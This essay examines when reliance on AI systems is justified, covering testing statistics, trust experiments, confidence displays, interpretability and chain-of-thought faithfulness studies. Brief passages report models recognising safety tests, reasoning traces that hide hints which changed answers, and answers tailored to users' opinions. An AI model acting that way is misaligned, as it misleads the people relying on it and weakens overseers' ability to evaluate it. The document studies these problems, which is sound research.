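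In Keith Lehrer's version of the story, a surgeon secretly implants a device in a patient's brain. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. The patient finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and accepts this without looking at a thermometer.

Both stories are a problem for the view that reliability alone justifies belief. They are less of a problem for relying on a system because of its record, since Norman has no such record. If he had written down 1,000 hunches, checked them against the newspapers and found them all correct, it would be hard to call his next belief irrational, even if he had no idea how his power worked. A person who relies on an excellent chatbot without knowing anything about its accuracy is more like the original Norman, because she has no good reason to expect good results, even if she gets them.

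Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence against having this power. If he were clairvoyant, he should have noticed by now that he kept forming beliefs he could not explain and that they usually turned out to be true. He has noticed no such pattern, so he should doubt his hunch. Beddor tests this reply by imagining Norman as a baby who believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. A baby has had no chance to collect evidence about his powers, and Beddor is inclined to think that his belief is justified, though not everyone shares that intuition. Adults who use computers are not like the baby, because they know that programs make mistakes and need some reason to think that the one they are using is accurate.

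Other reliabilists have changed the theory so that it requires such a reason. Juan Comesaña proposed that a justified belief must rest on evidence as well as come from a reliable process. But he later saw that even perfectly reliable evidence can be useless to someone who does not know what it means. In his example, a trainee doctor sees symptoms that only one disease can cause, but has never learned of the connection. The symptoms guarantee the diagnosis but give him no reason to make it. A score of 0.97 is similar if the user does not know how often outputs with that score are correct.

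Durán and Formanek also require reasons. A scientist can rely on a simulation without surveying its steps, but if she claims a method for checking simulations is reliable, she must be able to say why. This leads to a chain of checks. For instance, a simulation that starts from random numbers cannot be trusted if the program that generates them is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends. For most users, it probably ends with a tester they have some independent reason to trust.

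### What a test can establish

To build a record, someone needs a way to find the right answers without relying on the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable. Her investigation is worthless because it could never have shown that the gauge was wrong. A chatbot user makes the same mistake if she counts every answer she did not question as a success.

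If the answers have been checked independently, even a moderately large test gives a good estimate of average accuracy. If a program is right in 850 of 1,000 independent cases, its true accuracy is probably between about 83% and 87%. Such a test gives much weaker evidence about rare failures. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

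(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 1,000 cases without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Independent cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
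|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a system that failed once in 1,000 cases could have a true failure rate of almost 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. A test on 1,000 images from 50 patients provides less evidence than a test on 1,000 patients, because a program that misreads one image of a patient will probably misread the others too.

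Whether a possible failure rate of 0.3% matters depends on how much harm a failure would cause. It hardly matters for a program that suggests spelling corrections. For a program that sets chemotherapy doses, it could mean three dangerous doses for every 1,000 patients. If the acceptable rate is one in a million, testing alone would require about three million cases without a failure, which few developers can collect. The others would need other evidence or safeguards, such as a separate check that blocks any dose above a safe limit.

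### When new cases differ from the tests

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues point out that a good test result justifies trust only if the evaluation is trustworthy. They list three conditions for this. The data must represent what they are meant to, with correct labels and a realistic mix of cases. The process that generates the cases must not change much over time. The measure of success must match what the user trusts the system to do, so that only a system that can do it passes.

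Programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays early in the pandemic failed the condition about representative data. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers on such data. The classifiers did very well on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. They had learned to use features that differed between the collections, such as text markers at the edges of the images, instead of relying only on signs of disease in the lungs. A larger test drawn from the same collections would not have revealed the problem, because the markers would still have predicted the right answers.

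In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. One model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients, partly because they could not tell what else it had learned.

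The prediction about asthma was correct for patients who received the usual care. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma died with intensive care, 20% would have died without it, and 10% of other patients died. A model that gave patients with asthma a risk of 5% would pass any test on the hospitals' past records. But if a hospital sent them home because of that figure, their risk would rise to 20%. The tests measured how well the model predicted deaths under existing care, but doctors needed to know who would be in danger without that care.

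Both cases are old and are weak evidence of how accurate medical AI is in 2026, but the same mistakes can still occur wherever developers collect data in the same way. People disagree about what the cases show. Supporters of interpretable models point out that researchers found the asthma problem by reading a model's rules. Defenders of relying on track records reply that nobody had tested the model on the decision it was meant to support, and that its predictions might have been useful for a different purpose, such as finding patients who needed more than the usual care.

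Durán gives an example in which he thinks no accuracy figure would be enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Durán reports that it was right about 95% of the time, though the figure actually measures how well the network ranked the faces, not how often it was right. When the researchers retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face.

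We can explain much of what was wrong and still hold that a good record justifies reliance. The labels recorded who was wanted or convicted, which depends on the police and courts as well as on who commits crimes. The mix of cases was also unrealistic, as about 40% of the photographs showed people labelled as criminals. If the network classified 95% of each group correctly, about 93% of the people it flagged in the test would have carried the criminal label. In a population of 10,000 where only 1% carried the label, it would flag 95 of the 100 people who did and 495 of the 9,900 who didn't, so only about 16% of those it flagged would carry the label.

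Durán goes further and says the belief would be unjustified however accurate the network was. This is harder to accept if the network stayed accurate on new groups of people, since that would be evidence of some connection between the photographs and convictions. There would still be strong moral reasons not to treat anyone as a criminal on that basis.

Good behaviour in a test is also less likely to carry over to ordinary use if a model acts differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that some models had said during safety tests that they were being tested.

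### From the average to the single case

Even when the tests match use perfectly, the user learns only how often the system is right across a group of cases, and she has to decide about one of them. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem for reliabilism. In the standard example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near his house. We could describe the process that produced his belief as perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree in good light, and each of these may have a different success rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several ways of choosing among these descriptions, none of which everyone accepts.

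A doctor who uses a program to read scans faces the same choice. Suppose the program is right on 90% of 10,000 test scans, but on only 70% of the 200 that came from portable machines. Four of those 200 were of patients over 80, and it read three of them correctly. All three figures apply to a portable scan of an 85-year-old. The overall figure obscures the program's weakness on portable scans, while four scans are too few to be much use, since three correct out of four is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The figure for portable scans is probably the doctor's best guide, and with 200 cases, the true accuracy is likely to be roughly 63% to 76%.

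Narrowing the group to this scan alone would not help, because the program's accuracy on a single scan is either 0% or 100%, and the doctor would need to know the right answer to tell which. The philosopher James Beebe proposes using the broadest group that cannot be divided in a way that affects reliability. This is a sensible ideal, but it requires knowing which differences affect reliability. The doctor would not think to look up the results for portable scans unless she suspected that the type of machine could affect the program. Testers can discover such differences by dividing the cases in many ways, though with enough attempts some groups will look worse by chance. Knowing something about how the program works can help testers choose which differences to test.

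A system's average accuracy can still justify relying on it when nothing better is available, as it did for the user in the earlier example who could not tell easy cases from hard ones. But once a user has reason to think her case is unusual, the average is no longer a good estimate of the system's chance of getting it right.

### Wider tests, subgroups and monitoring

Defenders of reliance on a good record can accept most of these problems and answer that the remedy is better records. Developers can test a system in more places and under more conditions. Testing the COVID-19 classifiers at other hospitals showed that they were unreliable, and a hospital could have learned this without knowing anything about text markers. Testers can also look for the conditions under which accuracy breaks down, then limit the system to the tasks and settings where it has done well. If a system affects treatment,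 they can run a trial that compares patient outcomes with and without it. A careful trial of the pneumonia model could have shown whether it was safe to follow its advice on admissions, though the researchers would have had to protect patients from bad advice.

Good results in one place may not carry over to another. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. A hospital that wants to rely on such a system therefore has reason to test it on its own patients.

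Developers can also publish results for separate groups, such as patients of different ages or scans from different machines. This makes it easier to judge a single case, but it requires much more data. Suppose a test of 1,000 patients, 40 of them children, contains no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for the whole group but about 7% for the children. Jacovi and colleagues note that an advantage of test sets is that developers choose the cases, so they can include many more children than would turn up by chance.

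Uncertainty estimates for each case could also supplement a system's record. Durán and Jongsma say that these estimates could count as evidence of reliability when combined with other evidence. The estimates would need their own record to show that they are calibrated.

Finally, an organisation can keep checking a system after it starts using it. Jacovi and colleagues consider the cases a system meets in use the most trustworthy sample of its general behaviour. Continued checking also helps when a system's reliability changes over time. The philosopher Matthew Frise has pointed out that weather forecasts are more reliable now than twenty years ago, so it is unclear which part of a long record should count. The same question arises after every software update, because the record may belong to an earlier version.

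But monitoring takes time to reveal a problem. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, and a hospital checks its outputs in batches of 100, with an alarm if a batch contains ten or more errors. Before the fall, about 3% of batches would trigger a false alarm. After it, only about 55% of batches would trigger the alarm. Larger batches would make the alarm more accurate but slower.

The right answers may also arrive late or only for some cases. A biopsy may show whether a program was right to flag a scan, but if the program wrongly clears one, the mistake may go unnoticed until the missed tumour causes symptoms. A hospital that counts only biopsies would therefore overlook the program's most dangerous errors. It could find some of them by having doctors recheck a random sample of cleared scans. Monitoring may reveal rare, catastrophic failures too late, because the first sign of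 a problem could be the disaster.

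## How users respond to information about capability

A good record can justify relying on a system, but it helps only users who know about it and act on it. Users may learn about a system's capability from a published accuracy figure, their own experience, a confidence score on each output, or a description of the conditions in which the system fails. Each kind requires them to do something different.

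### Stated and observed accuracy

A user who reads that a model is 90% accurate has to decide whether the figure holds for her cases and compare it with her own accuracy, which she may never have measured. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how ordinary people use such figures. They asked 1,994 participants to predict, for 40 speed dates, whether one person would want to see the other again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's, and could then change their own.

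Some participants received no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in an earlier test. These figures were true because the researchers had built four models with different accuracies. They used dates for which all four models made the same predictions, so any systematic difference in reliance between the groups came from the stated figure.

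Participants told the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its prediction more often than those told 60% or 70% or given no figure. After 20 dates, all participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% in every group. The stated figure still affected how often participants switched on the remaining dates, but much less. It accounted for 1.4% of the variation between participants, down from about 6%.

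In a second experiment, with 757 participants, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. After participants saw the score of 55%, the accuracy they had read beforehand (60% or 90%) made no detectable difference. A third experiment, with 1,042 participants, varied the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates but kept its predictions for the last 20 the same. Participants followed the model more often if it had done better at the start, regardless of the accuracy they had read.

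Giving the observed score so much weight was partly sensible. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 55% or lower on 20 cases less than once in 10,000 attempts, so a score of 55% is good reason to doubt that the 90% figure applies. But such a model would score 80% or lower about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against the figure. The stated accuracies came from a test on 500 people. If the 20 dates were cases of the same kind, a participant who read 90% and saw 80% could pool the results to get 466 correct out of 520, or 89.6%, so her estimate should hardly change. It should change more if she suspects that the new cases differ from the test, as the X-rays from other hospitals did.

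Participants relied on the model too little even after they had seen both scores. Only 68 of the 1,994 had been at least as accurate as the model on the first 20 dates. Unless the others could tell when it was wrong, they would have done best to follow it every time. Yet when participants' first predictions differed from the model's, no group switched to the model's prediction more than about 60% of the time on average.

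Still, the feedback moved participants in the right direction. In every group, they agreed with the model more often after seeing the scores, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score only 80%. They seem to have compared the model's score with their own, as they needed to, instead of with the accuracy they had read at the start. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend that people try a task themselves before using a model for it.

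### Learning from experience

In the speed-dating experiments, the researchers tracked the system's accuracy for the participants. In ordinary use, people have to find out the right answers themselves, remember how often the system gave them, and adjust how much they rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this with a chatbot.

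In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then received advice on five of the questions from an assistant based on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Some students discussed each question with the assistant, and others saw only a one-line hint. On the first four of the five questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. Some students learned the right answer after each question, while others received no feedback.

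The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Feedback | Persuaded by conversation | Persuaded by hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
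| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Students who received feedback relied far more on the assistant with the good record. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much students relied on it, and in conversation the one with the bad record persuaded slightly more of them. The record made a significantly larger difference with feedback than without it. This is better evidence that feedback mattered than the non-significant result alone, which could mean that the groups were too small. Another experiment, with 128 students, ended with a question they were unsure about. Without feedback, an assistant that had been right four times persuaded 90% of students, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 89%.

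Even with feedback, students did not make full use of an assistant's track record. They could have benefited from the consistently wrong assistant by always choosing the other answer, yet 21% of them still followed its advice and gave up an answer they had been almost certain of.

The students who had seen the assistant succeed were the easiest to mislead. Its four correct answers gave them a reason to listen, but that is a very short record. By the formula for clean records, a system that fails 53% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting four cases in a row right. The experiment also changed the assistant's behaviour without warning, and nobody can anticipate such a change from a record alone.

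Students without feedback still noticed some signs of how reliable the assistant was. In the experiment with 128 students, those with the reliable assistant said afterwards that it had been wrong less often than other students said theirs had. Before the assistant had a track record, it was also more persuasive when it argued for the truth (88%) than for a falsehood (54%), though only on questions where students already had a confident opinion. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been dimly aware that the assistant was unreliable, but not enough to change their behavior.

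People also seem to start with high trust in chatbots, and experience either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. In a further experiment, paid participants received advice from either GPT-5 or another person, with feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants and human advisers persuaded 50%. Because users start with high trust, a lack of feedback allows overreliance to continue, whereas it would mostly cause underreliance if they started with little trust.

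People often ask chatbots questions and never learn whether the answers were right. They ask because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily spot a mistake. The outcome of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. Someone who doesn't get a job after a chatbot rewrote her application cannot tell whether the rewriting was to blame, and questions about a friend's motives or a historical event may never have a settled answer. In such cases, using a system for longer makes a person more familiar with it but provides little more evidence about its accuracy.

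She could also get some evidence from tests by people who knew the answers, or by asking the chatbot questions she can already answer. But a chatbot that does well on subjects she knows may do badly on those she doesn't, so her own tests are a poor substitute for a record on the kind of question she wants to ask.

### Confidence in the single case

An accuracy figure is an average, whether a user reads it or works it out herself. A confidence score for each output could help her judge when to trust the system more or less than its average accuracy warrants, but only if she notices the score and compares it with her own chance of being right on the same case.

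In an early test of confidence displays, McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots using a neural network that helped them detect and handle in-flight icing (*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*). They compared information about the system's overall reliability with a display of its confidence that changed during the flight. The changing display improved trust calibration, according to Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*.

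People can ignore a display of how reliable a system is, as Okamura and Yamada (2020) found in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to check it for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road or look at a photograph themselves. An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the drone was. In good weather, the drone was right 90% of the time. When a thunderstorm began, its accuracy fell to 50%, while participants who checked the photographs themselves were right about 86% of the time.

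Participants who had only this indicator checked 15% of the photographs themselves in good weather and 22% in bad weather, which was not a significant increase. During the storm, other groups also received a cue if a participant chose the drone's automatic inspection after choosing it for at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." Participants given the message went from checking 17% of the photographs themselves to checking 63%. The other cues raised the figure to around 40%, which was not significantly higher than with no cue.

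The message probably improved accuracy too, although the experiment was too small to establish this. If people are right 86% of the time and the drone 50%, a group that checks 22% of the photographs should be right about 58% of the time, and a group that checks 63% about 73%. The actual figures were 60% and 72%, but the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant. Of the 194 participants, 78 steered the drone off course and did not finish in time, which left fewer than 30 in each group.

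Some participants may also have kept using the drone to save time, since they had a time limit and checking a photograph took longer than an automatic inspection. Besides giving capability information, the successful message told participants that their choice was doubtful, and they may have followed this advice without forming a better idea of the drone's reliability. A designer can only give such advice if she knows when users do better than the system. Okamura and Yamada knew this because they had set the drone's accuracy themselves.

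Fukuchi and Yamada tried to show confidence scores only when they would help. Their participants transcribed 60 images of distorted characters, choosing for each image whether to do it themselves or leave it to an AI. A second program predicted how likely the participant was to choose the AI if its confidence score was shown and if it was not. The program left out the score unless doing so would take this likelihood much further from the AI's chance of success.

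When the researchers left out scores at random, participants who saw fewer scores made worse choices, but the number of scores made little difference when the program chose which to leave out. Such a program could spare users some interruptions without harming their decisions. However, the comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the researchers recruited the two groups separately.

The program's target is also questionable. It treats a user's reliance as well calibrated if she relies 80% of the time on an AI with an 80% chance of success. But if she has a 70% chance of being right on her own, she should rely on the AI every time. Relying on it 80% of the time would make her right in 78% of cases instead of 80%. A program that aims to improve decisions therefore has to estimate the user's accuracy too, as Ma and colleagues did.

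### Confidence scores that are wrong

Paying attention to confidence scores can make users do worse if the scores are inaccurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, choosing from three options each time. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

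| Average confidence shown | How often participants adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in the AI's confidence scores, in either direction, removed around 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Participants with an overconfident AI followed more wrong advice, and those with an underconfident AI rejected more correct advice. Only 26% of the first group and 29% of the second noticed the error. Most participants in both groups thought the scores were about right.

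Such an error would be hard to notice from experience. Suppose a system reports 80% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. A user would need about 110 cases with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Few people keep such records, so the developer has to make sure the scores are accurate.

In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem. But participants lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its confidence scores, even though it was as accurate as before. Ideally, they would have corrected the scores, for example by reading 80% as 70%. They followed less of the overconfident AI's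 wrong advice but rejected more of its good advice, and overall they did not do significantly better.

Telling users that a confidence score is wrong is therefore a poor substitute for correcting it. Users who are warned that a system is overconfident still have to work out how large the error is and remember that the system may be better than they are, and most can't do either without help.

### Uncertainty in chatbot answers

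Some claims in a chatbot's answer may be more doubtful than others, so designers also have to decide whether to give one confidence score for the whole answer, score each step of the argument, or mark individual words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared all three. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with answers generated in advance by GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before choosing their own answer.

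Of the three displays, a score for the whole answer is the easiest to use, provided that it is accurate. If the scores are for separate steps, the user has to combine them. When an answer depends on three independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 73%. Marks on individual words are even harder to interpret, because they show how much probability the model gave each word. A word's probability may be low only because "doctor" and "physician" fit equally well, and every word of a false statement may have a high probability. By the test for telling capability from process, such marks are process information unless someone has established how often the marked claims are wrong.

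Marking uncertain words increased how often people agreed with the chatbot, from 67% to 73% of answers. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the chatbot was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. The marks seem to have increased reliance overall without helping people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The scores for separate steps did not change how often people agreed with the chatbot, but participants who saw these scores in a diagram of the argument checked its answers less. They opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for participants who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. The diagram may have made them feel they had already examined the chatbot's answers thoroughly.

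None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, and all four groups were right between 62% and 66% of the time. One reason may be that the model was often confident in wrong answers, so no display of its confidence could have helped much. The displays differed in design as well as in detail, since one used a bar, another a diagram and the third coloured words. The diagram itself may have discouraged people from checking, whatever scores it contained.

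The wording of a chatbot's expressions of uncertainty can also affect how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers if the answers began with "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect. A designer who wants people to act on such statements therefore has to test the wording as well as the accuracy of the underlying estimate.

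### Descriptions of limits

The simplest way to describe a system's limits is to warn people that it makes mistakes, as many chatbots do. Such a warning applies equally to every answer, so users who take it seriously can only become more cautious about all of them. In the experiments on consistently wrong assistants, Jones and colleagues told participants that the assistant might not always be correct and asked them to think critically. The assistant still persuaded about nine in ten of the students who were unsure and received no feedback. Since every participant read the warning, we cannot tell whether it had any effect, but it was clearly not enough to keep most of these students from being misled.

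A more specific description, such as a statement that a car's automation fails in snow, gives the user something to act on, but she has to remember it, recognise the condition and take over in time. People may forget limits that they only read about. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) discusses a road study by Beggiato and colleagues, in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They read about its limits in the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose quickly after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limits they did not encounter dropped out of their understanding of the system.

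This is a poor way to learn from experience, because ten drives in good conditions provide no evidence about snow. The paper therefore argues that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the range of situations she has met rather than the distance she has driven. A driver who has driven thousands of kilometres on a clear motorway may still be a beginner in heavy rain.

Drivers can also experience a system's limit in practice before they meet it on the road. In a driving simulator, people who did not expect a malfunction trusted an automated car less after it failed and stopped at the roadside, although their trust recovered as they drove on without further problems. Others had learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and had experienced such a stop during practice. Their trust did not fall significantly after the same malfunction. They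 had received both a warning about the limit and process information about its cause, so we cannot tell which helped, and each group had only about a dozen people. Even if practice keeps a driver's trust stable after a failure, the driver may still not recognise the conditions that make another one likely.

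## Does knowing the process justify reliance?

Someone who knows how a system works can predict its behavior in cases that its test record doesn't cover. Suppose a program for setting chemotherapy doses ends with a rule that caps every dose at a safe limit. A pharmacist who reads the rule can see that the program will never recommend more than the limit for any patient. Testing alone would require millions of cases without a failure just to show that higher doses are extremely rare.

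Reading a system's rules can also reveal a fault before it harms anyone, as it did with the pneumonia model that had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If they could see the model, they would know to account for the seriousness of the crime themselves.

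These advantages suggest the following argument for relying on a system because of its process:

1. The account of the process that the user receives is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the output.
2. The user understands the account.
3. She knows what a good process for the task looks like, and sees that this is one.
4. A good process makes a correct output more likely.

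Therefore, reliance is justified.

The first three premises state what Jacovi and colleagues require for intrinsic trust, and the fourth connects the process to the results. If a user is 90% sure of each premise, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

A plausible explanation sounds like a good reason for the output, but it may not be faithful to how the system produced that output. Suppose a program rejects a man's loan application because of his postcode, but the explanation it gives is his short credit history. That may be a good reason to reject him. But a loan officer who relies on the explanation will expect the program to approve the man's neighbour, who has a long credit history, and it will reject her too because she has the same postcode.

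Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, study the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. They divide faithfulness into four requirements:

- **Causal relevance:** each stated step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer results from the stated reasoning, and not from some other cause that the reasoning merely rationalises.
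- **Completeness:** the account includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic.

They concede that soundness is not strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly and still describe that reasoning faithfully. Soundness fits better under the premise about good processes.

Developers often explain an opaque model by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because if the simple model matched the original completely, we could use it instead. If the two agree on 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user cannot know whether hers is one of them. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that these imitations tend to be least accurate near the boundary between one decision and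 another, where a user would most want an explanation.

A user can sometimes catch the most obvious errors by checking whether the two models give the same output for her case. But they can give the same output for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, a model that used race could imitate COMPAS while working differently.

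An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, but don't show how the classifier used them. In Rudin's example, the highlighted areas are almost the same whether the method is explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky or why it might show a flute.

Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. She denies that such models are always less accurate. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Having fewer inputs also reduces the chance of data-entry errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

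This is a strong case for interpretable models when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age. It is much weaker for chatbots, because nobody can replace one with three rules. The claim that explanations must be wrong also proves less than it seems to. Barez and colleagues do not require an account to list every computation, and they cite the philosopher Fleisher's argument that an idealised model may be enough for real understanding. An explanation that omits only minor influences could still help a loan officer predict what a program will do, but it must not omit anything that would have changed her mind.

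### Testing reasoning traces

Many language models produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is intermediate text written before the final answer. Readers can easily take this text for a record of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on this interpretation for their methods or safety claims, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

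The usual way to test whether traces are faithful is to plant a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used these steps:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

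If the model switches from B to C and its trace contains only a biological argument for C, the trace is missing something that affected the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now obsolete. They arranged the options in a series of questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often chose that position on later questions where it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

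Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint to test two models built to write long traces. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young notes that traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

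Young then tested 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. The trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The results also depended on the kind of hint and on how Young decided what counted as an acknowledgement. One method used a single language model as a judge, while the other searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

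| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is C | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data list C as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer C without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

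The gap in the professor's row probably arises because the search counted any trace with a phrase such as "professor believes", while the judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent analysis. The judge's stricter standard is better for deciding how far to rely on the answer.

A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed them.

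*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports similar tests on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, run by an automated research program developed at Redwood Research. Every model still followed some of the hints. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had reported that its recent models hardly followed such hints any more, which would have made the test useless. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI shows only a summary of these models' reasoning, so either the reasoning or the summary may have left out the hint.

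The same tests show why we should be careful when comparing results from different years. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, but this does not mean that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit. In the tests on thirty models, a recent judge also rated R1's traces as far more faithful than an older judge did, though both read the same text. The older judge's figure was close to the one from 2025.

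Multiple-choice hints are also unlike most of what influences a chatbot in ordinary use. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested a more realistic influence on 15 models. They gave each model signs of the user's opinions and asked it about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The model received these signs either in the user's message or through a tool, as when an assistant searches someone's email. When an answer followed the user's opinions, the researchers checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it.

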